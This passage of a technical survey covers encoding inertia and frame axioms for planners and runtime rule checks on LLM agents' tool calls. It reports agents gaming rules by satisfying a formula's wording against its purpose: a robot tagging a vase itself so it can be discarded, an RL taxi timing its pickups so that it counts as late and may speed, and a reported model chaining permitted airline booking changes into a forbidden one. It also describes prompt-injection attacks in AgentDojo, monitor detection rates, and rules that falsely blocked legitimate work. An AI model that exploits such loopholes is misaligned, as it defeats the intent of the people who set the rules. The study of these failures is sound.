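The experiments gave different results. Ernst and colleagues encoded a suite of problems that included blocks-world, logistics and Tower of Hanoi tasks, simplified the formulas and then measured their size. The two smallest encodings both used explanatory axioms, one with regular and one with simply split actions, and a randomized solver also solved them quickly. Ernst and colleagues warn that the solving times are hard to interpret, because the solver's settings might favour some encodings. The bitwise representation had the fewest variables before simplification, but with classical axioms it was the worst encoding of all because the simplifier could not reduce it much.

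They give two reasons why explanatory axioms succeed. First, most actions change few fluents, an advantage that should carry over to any specification with short lists. Second, explanatory axioms allow several compatible actions in one step, which shortens the plan and removes many exclusions. A specification that requires exactly one action per step doesn't gain this second benefit.

Classical frame axioms have the advantage of making exclusions unnecessary in these encodings. If two actions occur in the same step, each action's frame axioms require everything that action does not change to stay the same, so both actions must lead to the same state. The planner can then keep either action and drop the other. This is unsafe once the task contains an inertia conjunct. Suppose the vase carries the tag and a run makes both discard and shove true in the next state. Both actions remove the vase,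 so the frame axioms are satisfied, and the discard satisfies the conjunct. If the planner keeps only the shove, the plan violates the task. A specification whose exceptions name actions therefore needs the exclusions with either kind of frame axiom.

### Factoring

Splitting an action into its arguments helps most if each formula mentions only the arguments that matter, a practice Ernst and colleagues call factoring. For example, At(vase, hall) becomes false when the robot carries the vase from the hall, whatever the destination, so Carry1(vase) ∧ Carry2(hall) replaces a list of ten instances.

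The number of exclusions falls even more. The designer requires each argument of carry to have at most one value, which takes 3 × 45 = 135 exclusions, rather than separating every pair of carry actions. Separating carry from the other 24 actions takes another 240, using only its first argument, and separating those 24 from each other takes 276. The total is 651 instead of 523,776.

In the experiments, factoring reduced the simply split explanatory encoding to 46% of its variables, 30% of its clauses and 20% of its literals. But factoring does not shrink the frame and effect axioms when the fluents have as many arguments as the action. For example, if the designer adds a fluent Moved(x, p, q), which records that the robot has taken x from p to q, the fluent's list must include all three arguments.

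Factored formulas must also rule out incomplete actions. Otherwise, a run could make Carry1(vase) and Carry2(hall) true without specifying a destination, and the vase could leave the hall although no carry had taken place. Ernst and colleagues add axioms that require every part of an action to be true if any part is. Splitting also prevents a specification from describing two carries at once, because nothing would connect each object with its own destination.

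A designer might prefer to eliminate the action propositions, especially if the planning tool accepts only fluents in goals. Kautz and colleagues show that for one family of encodings this can make the formula exponentially larger, whereas eliminating the fluents increases its size only polynomially. If three actions can make a fact true and each has two preconditions, removing the actions leaves a disjunction of three pairs of preconditions, which expands into 2³ = 8 clauses. A worse problem for an inertia conjunct is that shoving and discarding a tagged vase change the fluents in the same way, so a formula without actions cannot permit one and forbid the other.

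*Lifted Sequential Planning with Lazy Constraint Generation Solvers* (Singh, Ramirez and colleagues, 2023) avoids grounding by reviving another encoding from the 1996 paper. In this encoding, the solver chooses each action's arguments and links every precondition to the earlier step that made it true. It needs no frame axioms. A planner using it clearly outperformed leading optimal planners on problems designed to be hard to ground, and did well on standard problems when the plans were short. But the encoding has no variables for the state at each step, so an inertia conjunct that compares two successive states would have to be rewritten as a restriction on the choice of actions.

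### Formula length and solving cost

Even a short formula can require a lot of computation to solve. The automaton for an LTL formula can be exponentially larger than the formula, and *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* notes that synthesis remains doubly exponential in the worst case even when the logic is restricted to finite runs. In *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) say the main difficulty is building a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which reads the run one state at a time and tracks what the formula still requires.

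For an inertia conjunct this machine is tiny. Take □(F ∧ ○¬F → ○a ∨ ○b), which lets only a and b make F false. Its DFA needs three states:

- "Free", while F is false.
- "Bound", while F is true. If F then becomes false, the machine returns to "free" if a or b has just occurred, and otherwise moves to "violated".
- "Violated", which it never leaves.

If a tool builds one such DFA for each of the building's 40 fluents and then combines them explicitly, the result can have 2⁴⁰ combinations of "free" and "bound", or about 1.1 trillion. But each DFA only records whether its fluent is true, which the building's state already records, so combining them adds no information until something violates a conjunct.

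The designer can avoid these automata by giving the solver the conjuncts as part of the transition relation, a Boolean formula that is true of exactly the permitted steps. With primes for next values, the example becomes F ∧ ¬F′ → a′ ∨ b′. Only the goal ◇Delivered then needs an automaton, which has two states. The transition relation can fully express the conjunct because the conjunct never compares more than two successive states.

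Solvers rarely list the steps of such a relation one by one. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) encodes states, transitions and accepting conditions as Boolean formulas, so the solver can process whole sets of states with Boolean operations. A prototype in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) stores its automata as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), without computing their explicit product. A BDD is a graph that represents a Boolean formula as a series of tests on its variables in a fixed order, with identical parts merged.

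The order of the variables can affect the size of a BDD more than the length of the formula does. For example, a step in which nothing changes satisfies F ≡ F′ for all 40 fluents. If the BDD tests each fluent's present value immediately followed by its next value, it needs three nodes per fluent, or 120. If it tests all the present values before any of the next ones, it needs more than a trillion nodes to distinguish every combination of the 40 values. Inertia consists largely of such equalities, so a designer who can set the order should keep each fluent next to its primed copy.

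This also means that the per-action form takes less space than its length suggests. In Maderbacher and Bloem's *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), each action has an update that gives every state variable a next value, so a variable that the action does not change needs an equation such as x′ = x. The updates for the building contain all 1,000 pairs when written out, but the equalities take little space in a good order.

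*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of GR(1) synthesis as O(n³mk) for a game with n states, m recurring assumptions and k recurring guarantees. An inertia conjunct over existing propositions increases none of these three numbers, but each new proposition can double n. The conjunct does change the transition relation, which the solver uses each time it computes the states from which the controller can force the game into a given set.

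### Measurements from robot synthesis

Conner and colleagues measured how the action representation affects GR(1) synthesis. One version of their specifications had a separate proposition for each robot capability, and pairwise exclusions between the propositions. The other used a single numeric selector, which corresponds to the bitwise representation of 1997. For the quadcopter, a 6-bit selector replaced 51 propositions and removed the need for the 1,275 exclusions between them.

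The selector was usually faster. In a simulated household with doors to open, synthesis took 235 seconds with the selector and 25,842 seconds with separate propositions, although both controllers had 27 states after simplification. This comparison used only one order of the variables. With the selector, the household specification took 99 times as long under the slowest order tested as under the fastest. In a river-crossing puzzle, the selector was slower on average over random orders, taking 91 milliseconds against 54 for separate propositions. Conner and colleagues conclude that the number of propositions does not reliably predict how long synthesis takes. The selector did better here than the bitwise encoding did in 1997, possibly because BDDs do not require the conversion into clauses.

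Their experiments also show how much additional memory can slow synthesis. The optional memory of outstanding completions adds a proposition for each capability that can fail. Each of these propositions has four one-step rules, including an inertia conjunct that preserves its value while the capability is inactive. For the quadcopter, this added 33 propositions and raised the average synthesis time from 9 to 167 seconds with the selector, and from 20 to 2,765 seconds with separate propositions. These increases reflect both the new propositions and their rules, so they do not show how much time an inertia conjunct adds for a fluent that the specification already contains. They do suggest caution about recording past events in extra fluents such as Disturbed.

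### Limits in 2025 and 2026

*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) describes LTLf synthesis as approaching the performance and scalability of model checking, but says the difficulty of making automata deterministic has long limited synthesis for full LTL. It translates LTL into a logic whose reasoning mostly uses the simpler finite-run automata.

A task with many inertia conjuncts is a large conjunction of small formulas, the case Li and colleagues address. Earlier tools either combined and minimized the automata before solving the game or built a single automaton while solving it, and neither method was always better. Li and colleagues combine the parts during solving and discard unneeded states before or during each combination. Their tool solves a notable number of problems that other solvers cannot.

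*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) studies agents that receive new goals while they are already acting. Storing each goal's automaton produced new strategies faster than translating the remaining goals again. Storing the automata would also help a designer who adds inertia conjuncts one at a time. On the larger problems of one benchmark family, Tireworld, both methods still ran out of memory while constructing the game.

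Treating the conjuncts as optional objectives can require even more computation. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, the algorithm that finds the most valuable set of formulas a controller can guarantee may have to try every subset, and 40 inertia conjuncts have 2⁴⁰ subsets. *Multi-Property Synthesis* instead builds one game for all sets of goals and determines in a single computation which sets a controller can achieve.

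For GR(1), *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) tests problems with up to nine interacting components of up to nine states each, which can combine into 9⁹ (about 387 million) states. Its method also works on the components separately instead of starting from the whole system. Some practical specifications still take most of a day. Conner and colleagues had no answer after 24 hours on their original computer for one version of the quadcopter specification with the selector and the additional memory, and a faster computer needed 16.6 hours.

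## Choosing the action list and what happens when it is incomplete

Every formula so far depends on a list of named actions that the designer wrote before the robot started work. Suppose the designer forgot that the robot can shove things, so none of the formulas mentions shove. The consequences depend on the form of the formulas and on whether they describe the corridor or constrain the robot.

| Formulas that omit shove | Used as a description | Used as a demand |
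|---|---|---|
| Closure, one formula per fluent | A shove leaves the vase standing. | A shove that removes the vase is a violation. |
| Frame axioms, one per action | A shove can have any outcome. | Every shove is allowed. |

Given the closure description, the planner again treats a shove as harmless. The closure demand, □(Present ∧ ○¬Present → Waste ∧ ○discard), protects the vase despite the omission, because it allows the vase to be removed only by discarding it once it is tagged as waste.

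Per-action frame axioms constrain only the actions they name. If they omit shove, then treating them as a demand on the agent places no restriction on shoving. If they are instead treated as a description of what actions do, they allow shove to change any fluent, so a planner searching for any run that satisfies ◇Delivered can choose one in which the shove delivers the parcel.

The closure demand catches an unlisted action only if the value of Present comes from observation. If the robot's monitor calculates the value from a model in which shoves are harmless, it will record the vase as standing even after a shove has broken it. Even with a camera, a robot that plans with this model discovers the violation only after the vase falls. To stop unlisted actions in advance, the designer can add an allow-list, □(start ∨ tag ∨ discard ∨ pass ∨ walk), as a further demand. This also blocks unlisted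 actions that do no harm.

### Rules for language-model tool calls

A language-model agent acts on other software by calling tools, which are named functions with arguments. These tools are a ready-made action list, and several recent systems check each call against explicit rules before it runs.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about the order of tool calls. One rule requires the agent to identify a customer by email before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The record of past calls may not show who owns an order, so the tools' developers supply read-only functions that look up the owner. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) writes its rules in LTLf, with propositions about which tool the agent called, the call's arguments and results, and running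 totals such as the number of refunds so far.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a company's written policy. A language model translates the policy into rules that tie named tools to one of 34 conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and a program then repairs or rejects faulty rules. At run time, the facts come only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

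All three systems allow a call unless a rule forbids it, so an unlisted tool is normally unrestricted, as shove is under the per-action frame axioms. Kamath and colleagues rely on this in a correctness proof. They give the agent an extra tool, emit_error, which records an error message, and argue that calling it cannot break compliance because no rule refers to it. This argument is harmless for a tool with no effects, but it would also apply to an unlisted tool that deletes the database. In Xiao and colleagues' system, however, a rule can require a particular tool as the next action, which rules out every other call, listed or not.

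The measured results come from simulated customer service. Each cell gives the figure without the rules and then with them.

| System | Setting and model | Violations | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | shop, Qwen3-32B | 62.3% → 0% of tasks | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues | shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% → 0% of tasks | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues | airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% → 0% of tasks | 42.0% → 43.5% |
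| Xiao and colleagues | seven domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% → 2% of forbidden tasks | 91% → 90% |
| Yu and colleagues | airline, Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% of state-changing calls | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | shop, Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% of state-changing calls | 52.4% → 50.2% |

Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also complied, which favours the agents with rules. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the agent with rules made 116 state-changing calls, compared with 353 for the agent without rules. Neither of their differences in single-attempt success is statistically significant, although the airline agent became significantly more consistent over two to four attempts.

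A violation rate also depends on the list of rules used to measure it. Yu and colleagues scored their agents with a separate, hand-written set of rules. An audit found that the set for the shop missed some refunds to the wrong payment method and some exchanges of an item for itself. After they added two rules to the scoring, the measured rate for the protected agent rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although its behavior had not changed. Of the 40 violations that the system allowed, 21 fell under those two rules. Another nine were calls to a tool that changes a customer's address. The policy requires the customer to confirm such changes, but the system's confirmation rule omitted this tool from its list.

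Xiao and colleagues found the same weakness when they replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Their rules caught 75.1%. Telling the checker with certainty whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining quarter to missing rules. Such gaps are hard to see. In the airline benchmark, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78% of a cheap agent's failures left the database in a wrong state without a tool error. In a small, unreplicated experiment, deterministic checks raised the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%.

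### Broad and narrow actions

An exception permits every change that its action can make under the stated condition. This is acceptable for discard, which does one thing, but many software agents have a tool that runs any shell command. Suppose the agent must use this tool to delete old log files. The conjunct for a log file is then □(Log ∧ ○¬Log → ○shell), where Log means that the file exists. The designer must also list shell for every other file the agent may have to delete, so the conjuncts don't protect any of those files from shell commands. If the designer leaves shell off the lists, the agent cannot delete the files without violating the conjuncts.

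Replacing the shell with separate tools for writing and deleting makes the lists informative again, but with one instance of each tool per file, 1,000 files need 2,000 ground actions. A compromise is to put a condition on the command's arguments. Xiao and colleagues' vocabulary can test whether an argument matches a pattern and whether a call's file paths lie in a permitted set, so an exception could cover only commands whose paths lie in the log folder. But a command that names only paths in the log folder would pass this test even if it starts a script that deletes files elsewhere.

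Prohibiting too broad an action blocks legitimate work. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, one tool can change both the flights and the cabin class of a booking. The policy forbids changing basic-economy flights but permits changing the cabin, and the compiled rule blocks the whole tool for basic-economy bookings. Yu and colleagues reviewed a sample of refusals. All 15 from this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four were clearly false refusals. The hand-written scoring rules treated the tool the same way, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal the mistake.

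Grouping tools into classes causes similar problems. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) assign tools to five classes by fragments of their names, so a tool with "delete" or "cancel" in its name is classed as destructive. Their rules require approval before each risky action. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Those runs contain no approvals, so every risky action raised an alarm. Together, the five rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs.

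In the banking part of AgentDojo, the rule for money transfers flagged 79.2% of successful attacks but also 11 of 25 harmless runs, since the agent's legitimate work includes transferring money. Kekatos and colleagues then restricted the rule to transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. The narrower rule flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 6 of the harmless runs.

A designer should therefore split an action if only some uses of it are acceptable, unless a condition on the current state already separates those uses from the others. Discard doesn't need splitting, because Waste distinguishes the acceptable use.

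### Renamed, composite and new actions

The lists also need maintenance. If a software update renames discard to dispose, the exception for discard no longer matches anything, so the next legitimate disposal counts as a violation and someone will probably complain. If the specification instead forbade shove by name and the update renamed it to push, the ban would no longer apply, and nobody would notice until the vase broke.

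A renamed argument can also silently disable a rule. When Yu and colleagues compiled rules for AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one rule checked a call's "recipient" argument but was attached to a tool without an argument of that name, so it never blocked anything. Attackers' instructions led to an executed call in 15 of 105 test cases. Changing the rule to check any target argument stopped all 15, but success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because the broader rule also blocked legitimate targets.

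Matching fragments of names avoids some of this upkeep but introduces other errors. Kekatos and colleagues initially treated "ack" (for "acknowledge") as a sign of approval, which also matched unrelated Slack tools. Their corrected method classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names exactly right. A tool that matches no class produces no event, so the monitor cannot react to it. In a second collection of 483 recorded attacks, 136 ended with an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar.

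A composite action performs several steps under one name. Suppose the robot gains an action called clear-way, which tags the vase and then discards it. The log records this as a single step from a standing, untagged vase to a missing one. The inertia conjunct rejects that step because Waste is false beforehand and the action isn't named discard, although it would accept tagging and discarding as two separate steps. Adding clear-way as an unconditional exception fixes this, but would also permit a later version of clear-way that shoves the vase. A composite action can also hide changes. If the robot moves the vase aside, passes and puts it back in one action, Present is true before and after, so the formula doesn't detect the move. The original formulas work again if the log records the component steps.

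When a wholly new action is added to the building with 40 fluents, per-action frame axioms used as demands need an entry for each fluent the action must leave alone. Closure demands need no change unless the designer wants to accept some of the action's effects. Either way, the description of the world must include the action's effects. If the designer forgets to update the demands, closure at worst blocks a legitimate action, but frame axioms can let the agent break the vase.

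Restricting everything by default can still block too much. In one of Yu and colleagues' compilations, the instruction to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. No conversation could have got past that step. Their compiler finds such deadlocks and exempts the tools that lift the restriction. It also checks that the tools a rule names exist. Whenever the software changes, a designer should also list every available tool that no formula mentions.

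### Changes that no fluent records

Closure restricts how unlisted actions can affect listed fluents, but it does not restrict how any action affects an unlisted fluent. If the robot bumps the vase and cracks it, the vase is still in its place, so Present stays true and the damage violates no formula. The designer can add a fluent Intact with its own conjunct, □(Intact ∧ ○¬Intact → Waste ∧ ○discard), but only if the robot can detect cracks.

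In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect such gaps to become more common. In the past, the same people often wrote a planning model and its goal together, so the goal covered what the model could represent. If a program learns the model from data, the person who states the goal may not know which fluents the model contains or exactly what they mean, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". If the model has no fluent for some kind of damage, that person cannot directly rule the damage out, even if they foresee it.

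Klassen and colleagues also see an opportunity in learned models. A model built for general use may have a very large vocabulary, including a fluent for a broken vase that nobody thought to mention in the goal. An algorithm can then detect the breakage as a side effect and try to avoid it. In the approach described here, a program could generate an inertia conjunct for every fluent in the model and leave the designer to supply the exceptions. Listing them could take a long time, because a large vocabulary also contains many fluents that change harmlessly, such as the robot's battery level. All of this is possible only if the learning algorithm keeps fluents that are irrelevant to the goals people usually state, so Klassen and colleagues call for more work on learning effects on such fluents.

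Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable. Designers cannot specify every precondition and indirect effect, and they have limited information about where people will use the system. In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model contains only what it needs to move the box quickly. The robot can learn from feedback to avoid the rug, but only if its state representation is detailed enough to capture the problem. Otherwise, people can change the surroundings, which requires no new fluent. In the corridor, someone could put the vase on a shelf.

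For language-model agents, the missing fluents are often database records. Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections of recorded runs and found no structured information about state changes in any of them, so nobody can evaluate an inertia conjunct over database records on these logs. They propose a log format with twelve fields per event, including the state before and after each action. When scoring recorded customer-service runs, Xiao and colleagues kept 37 policy rules that they could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that needed facts from the database.

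Some newer benchmarks score unwanted changes separately from the goal. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three models reached the goal in 94–97% of 115 tasks but caused side effects in 18–25%. Telling the models to ask before making risky changes reduced side effects to 5–12%, but also reduced goal success to 79–84%. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has tasks with forbidden actions, forbidden arguments and protected parts of the state. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met every task requirement in only 66.8%. A check on protected state can catch a change no matter which tool made it, as an inertia conjunct does.

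### Adding an unlisted action and an unlisted effect

A designer can test for both kinds of gap in a simulator. The test starts from a specification that handles the known runs correctly, so that the detour satisfies it and the shove violates it. The tester then changes the simulator without editing the specification and replays a fixed run. In the corridor, closure and per-action frame axioms, both used as demands, give these results:

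| Change to the simulator | Run | Closure for Present | Frame axioms for tag, pass and walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new action, kick, removes the vase | kick, pass | violated | satisfied |
| Tagging also topples the vase | tag, pass | violated | violated |
| The first walk cracks the vase | walk, five times | satisfied | satisfied |

The frame axioms don't detect the kick because none of them mentions it, but they do detect the faulty tag because the axiom for tag requires Present to stay the same. Neither specification detects the crack. If the designer adds Intact and its conjunct, the last run becomes a violation at the first step.

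The tester has to take the fluents' values from the simulator's real state, not from the robot's model, which may share the specification's gaps. The tester should also evaluate the demand separately from the assumptions. Suppose the specification assumes that one of the original five actions occurs at every step. A kick breaks this assumption, which releases the robot from its guarantees. A tester who checks only the specification as a whole would conclude that the robot behaved correctly.

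The added-action test finds missing restrictions, but the designer also needs a test for excessive ones. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over recorded runs in which an unprotected agent completed its task, and count how often each rule would have blocked a call. In a trial for a telephone company, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, and would have blocked 47 of the 49 requests in successful runs. The rule had passed every structural check because it named a real tool and a real condition.

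## How an agent can satisfy the formula through its exceptions

Even if the specification names every relevant action and fluent, the robot can still use the exception against its purpose. The household accepts the discarding of tagged items so that the robot can clear away rubbish:

□(Present ∧ ○¬Present → Waste ∧ ○discard)

The formula requires the vase to carry a tag when the robot discards it. It doesn't require anyone to have wanted the vase thrown away, and the robot can attach the tag itself. The run "tag, discard, pass" therefore satisfies the conjunct in every state:

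| State | True fluents | Next action | Why the conjunct holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present | tag | The vase stays in its place. |
| 1 | Present, Waste | discard | The vase disappears, but it has a tag and the next action is discard. |
| 2 | Waste | pass | The vase is already gone. |
| 3 | Waste, Delivered | none | There is no next state. |

### Penalties and rewards

With the earlier rewards (10 for a delivery, minus 1 per step) and a penalty of p for each violation, the shove earns 8 − p, the exception route "tag, discard, pass" earns 7 and the detour earns 5. The exception route is best for every p above 1, because it never incurs the penalty. The detour earns more than the shove once p exceeds 3, but always 2 less than the exception route. The exception route still earns more than the detour if later rewards are discounted. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the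 difference is γ²(10 + γ − 9γ²), which is positive for every γ above 0 and up to 1.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, measured how agents respond to rising penalties in Pac-Man, where eating ghosts earns points. They forbade eating ghosts and tried penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. As the penalty rose, violations and scores both fell and then levelled off. Their rule had no exception, so the agents on this plateau were complying with it. In the corridor, the plateau begins at p = 1, and from there on the robot throws away the vase.

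The designer could instead reward the robot for compliance. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues proposed training agents this way in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), with extra rewards for satisfying LTLf formulas. Suppose the robot receives r for every step that satisfies the conjunct. It then receives a total of 7 + 3r on the exception route and 5 + 5r on the detour, so the detour is better only if r exceeds 1. But then the reward for each additional step exceeds the step's penalty, and the robot does best by tagging the vase forever and never delivering the parcel.

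Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) report agents delaying in this way in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. In their game, a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, and a rule forbids taking wood from trees. The merchant satisfies the rule wherever there is no tree, so it can collect the reward for compliance by staying put. In a small worked example with γ = 0.9, the reward per step must exceed 103.1 to stop the merchant from taking the wood, but it must be below 60.0 to stop the merchant from staying in an area full of bandits instead of going to market, so no reward meets both conditions. Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalize violations and give nothing for compliance, which removes the reason to delay. In the corridor, this change brings back the penalty p and the exception route.

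### Four ways to use an exception

By tagging the vase, the agent makes an exception's condition true. It can do the same for any conjunct of the form □(F ∧ ○¬F → C ∧ ○b) if it has some way to bring about C. The agent then performs b, and F changes with no violation.

An exception without a condition can fail too. Suppose the robot also mops the corridor, which topples the vase half the time, and the household accepts such accidents:

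□(Present ∧ ○¬Present → ○mop)

A robot with a parcel can mop a clean floor until the vase falls. One such run is {Present}, {Present, mop}, {mop}, {pass, Delivered}, where the first attempt leaves the vase standing. Knocking it over takes two attempts on average, so the expected reward is 7, again more than the detour earns. The designer listed mop because an accident may happen during useful work, but here the robot mops only to cause one.

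If several actions can occur at once, an agent can also satisfy the formula by performing a listed action alongside the unlisted one that causes the change. Calvanese and colleagues note that their encoding extends easily to concurrent actions. The designer would drop the conjunct that allows only one action per step, and a robot with two arms could then mop and shove together. The run {Present}, {mop, shove}, {pass, Delivered} satisfies the mopping formula and earns 8, because the formula requires mopping in the step where the vase disappears but doesn't require mopping to be the cause. Replacing ○mop with ○mop ∧ ○¬shove rules out this run, but the designer must also exclude every other action that could have removed the vase.

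Finally, an agent can reach a forbidden total through permitted steps. Suppose the floor has marks numbered from 0, the vase stands at mark 0, and the household doesn't mind if the robot slides it along by one mark. The designer writes a conjunct for each mark k:

□(At(k) ∧ ○¬At(k) → ○slide ∧ ○At(k+1))

If the corridor is passable once the vase reaches mark 2, the robot can slide it twice and pass, earning 7. The run is {At(0)}, {slide, At(1)}, {slide, At(2)}, {pass, At(2), Delivered}. Each slide satisfies the formula, which constrains only neighbouring states and so does not rule out moving the vase too far from where it began.

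Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, study harms that depend on a whole run. In their example, passengers may tolerate a self-driving car that occasionally speeds through a puddle, but not one that often splashes pedestrians. The car's state doesn't include how many puddles it has sped through, and a penalty for each puddle may not add up to the harm of the whole trip. They learn a small automaton from trips that people labelled by severity, and the planner uses it to limit how often harmful trips occur. For a fixed limit, such as at most three puddles, a designer could write a counter by hand.

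### Evidence from analogous rules

No published experiment appears to measure how often agents exploit the exceptions in an inertia conjunct. The nearest evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which language-model agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Its airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy booking but lets customers upgrade the cabin. Let Original mean that a booking has its original flights, and Basic that it has a basic-economy fare. The rule then has the same shape as the rule for the vase:

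□(Original ∧ ○¬Original → ¬Basic ∧ ○modify)

An agent can satisfy the formula by upgrading the cabin, modifying the flights and then downgrading again. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model found this sequence without being told to look for it. The model also cancelled bookings and made new ones, a series of permitted steps that together produce the forbidden change. Both behaviours persisted across several versions of the model during training. The model was using the loopholes to help customers, and in one case it dwelt in its reasoning on the distress of a customer whose relative had died. So an agent may exploit an exception without gaining anything for itself beyond completing the request.

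These workarounds lowered the model's score because the benchmark counted a refusal as the correct response. The score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% on a corrected version of the airline tasks, but the corrections also fixed other problems, so the difference doesn't measure how often the model used a loophole.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, disputes that these are agent errors. Cao examined 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and found that gaps in the policy affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. On the two tasks where upgrading first would get around the rule, the agents gave the expected answer in 7 of 24 runs. GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, and Kimi was the most cautious. Cao regards both the workaround and the refusal as defensible because the policy does not specify whether the two permissions combine. The benchmark's maintainers later revised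 both tasks so that the workaround is correct in one and wrong in the other, but they did not change the policy.

A temporal-logic formula removes this ambiguity, but it may not resolve it the way the designer wants. The formula for flights clearly permits upgrading first. If the airline meant to forbid that, the formula is wrong, and an agent that follows it exactly will produce the unwanted result every time.

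Reinforcement learning experiments are closer to the corridor because they use explicit rules. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for behaviour that follows a rule's formal terms but circumvents its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that learned to do this. The taxi had to keep to a speed limit unless it was late, and the rules counted it as late whenever it carried a passenger in the evening. In one version of the task, the taxi lost no reward by waiting before it picked up a passenger. After two million training steps, it waited until evening to pick up its passenger, then drove fast. It earned the highest possible reward, 140.5, with no violations.

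The Pac-Man study measured how much agents use an exception that is always available. Under a complete ban, agents trained with the learning method DQN ate 0.009 ghosts per game and scored 869 points. When the rule permitted eating blue ghosts, they ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game and scored 1,214. Agents trained without any rule ate 1.85 blue ghosts, so the DQN agents ate about as many as if there had been no ban. Agents trained with another method, PPO, ate only 0.73, probably because they had more trouble telling the ghosts apart. The permission existed only to let agents eat blue ghosts, so using it was not misuse. The results suggest that a designer should expect a trained agent to take a profitable exception whenever it can recognize one.

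Research on ambiguous instructions offers a looser analogy. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tests models whose goal conflicts with the user's, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible while still complying with a request to give some away. A model can choose the reading of the request that best serves its goal. In the corridor example, the formula has only one reading, and the robot changes the facts instead.

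### Repairing the exception

There are several possible repairs for the vase example. To compare them, suppose every violation carries a penalty of 4. The shove is then worth 4, which is worse than the detour. The vase starts without a tag.

| Change to the specification | Best route | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | tag, discard, pass | 7 |
| at most one discard per run | tag, discard, pass | 7 |
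| the vase must also be chipped, and the robot can chip it | tag, chip, discard, pass | 6 |
| only staff may tag the vase | detour | 5 |
| the vase must have had its tag at the start | detour | 5 |
| no exception | detour | 5 |

Limiting how often the robot can use an exception doesn't always help. The formula □(discard → ¬○◇discard) allows one discard, and the robot needs to discard only one vase. Such limits work better when what is forbidden is a total that builds up over repeated actions. Replacing discard with slide in the formula would make the second slide a violation, and the detour would then be the best option.

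The limit must also apply to how many times the agent uses the exception. In the merchant game, Neufeld and colleagues permitted taking wood only when the merchant had none. The trained merchant took wood once, but it couldn't turn back on the map. A merchant that could put its wood down and return to the trees could satisfy the condition repeatedly. The shop tasks in τ²-bench have a firmer limit, since an order that an agent has modified gets a status that blocks further changes. Cao found two ambiguities in the shop policy, but neither affected any task, because the tools rejected the calls that would have exploited them.

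Narrowing the condition makes the exception route longer but still leaves it available. If the vase must be both tagged and chipped, the robot spends one more step chipping it and still earns more than it would on the detour. A second extra condition of this kind would make the two routes tie at 5, and only a third would make the detour better. The narrower exception also leads the robot to damage the vase.

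Protecting the condition itself is more effective. Let staff be an input that is true when a member of staff has just tagged the vase. The designer adds an inertia conjunct for Waste:

□(¬Waste ∧ ○Waste → ○staff)

Now the robot violates this formula by attaching the tag, so the exception route earns 7 − 4 = 3. In general, the detour is best if the penalty for breaking this conjunct is above 2 and the penalty for breaking the conjunct for Present is above 3.

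The new conjunct also has an exception. If staff tag every chipped vase they see, the robot can chip the vase and let them tag it. The designer then needs a conjunct for Chipped, and if that conjunct permits chips caused by mopping, the robot has a reason to mop. Every condition in an exception needs a conjunct to protect it, and that conjunct's exceptions may introduce further conditions.

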